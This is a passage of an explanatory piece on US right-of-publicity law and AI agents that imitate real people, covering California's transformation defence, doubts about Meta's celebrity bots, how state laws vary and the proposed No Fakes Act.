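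California law also provides a defence for work that significantly transforms a person's likeness. Platforms and their users have a legitimate interest in this defence, because without it celebrities could suppress satire as well as counterfeits. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters he doubted the defence would protect Meta's celebrity bots, since they just used the stars' images. There should be more doubt about an agent like MindEcho's, because its builders try to add as little of their own as possible, and a more faithful agent is harder to defend as a transformation of the person's likeness.

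These rights vary from state to state. FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026) quotes Angwin's explanation that some states restrict only advertising while others restrict all commercial uses, and that some protect only celebrities while others protect everyone. She wants a federal law, but considers the proposed No Fakes Act, which would ban AI-generated "digital replicas" of people without their consent, too narrow. Under current state laws, Taylor Swift has a plausible claim in many places, but a skincare creator with 40,000 followers might be able to bring a claim over an agent in one state and not over the same agent in another.
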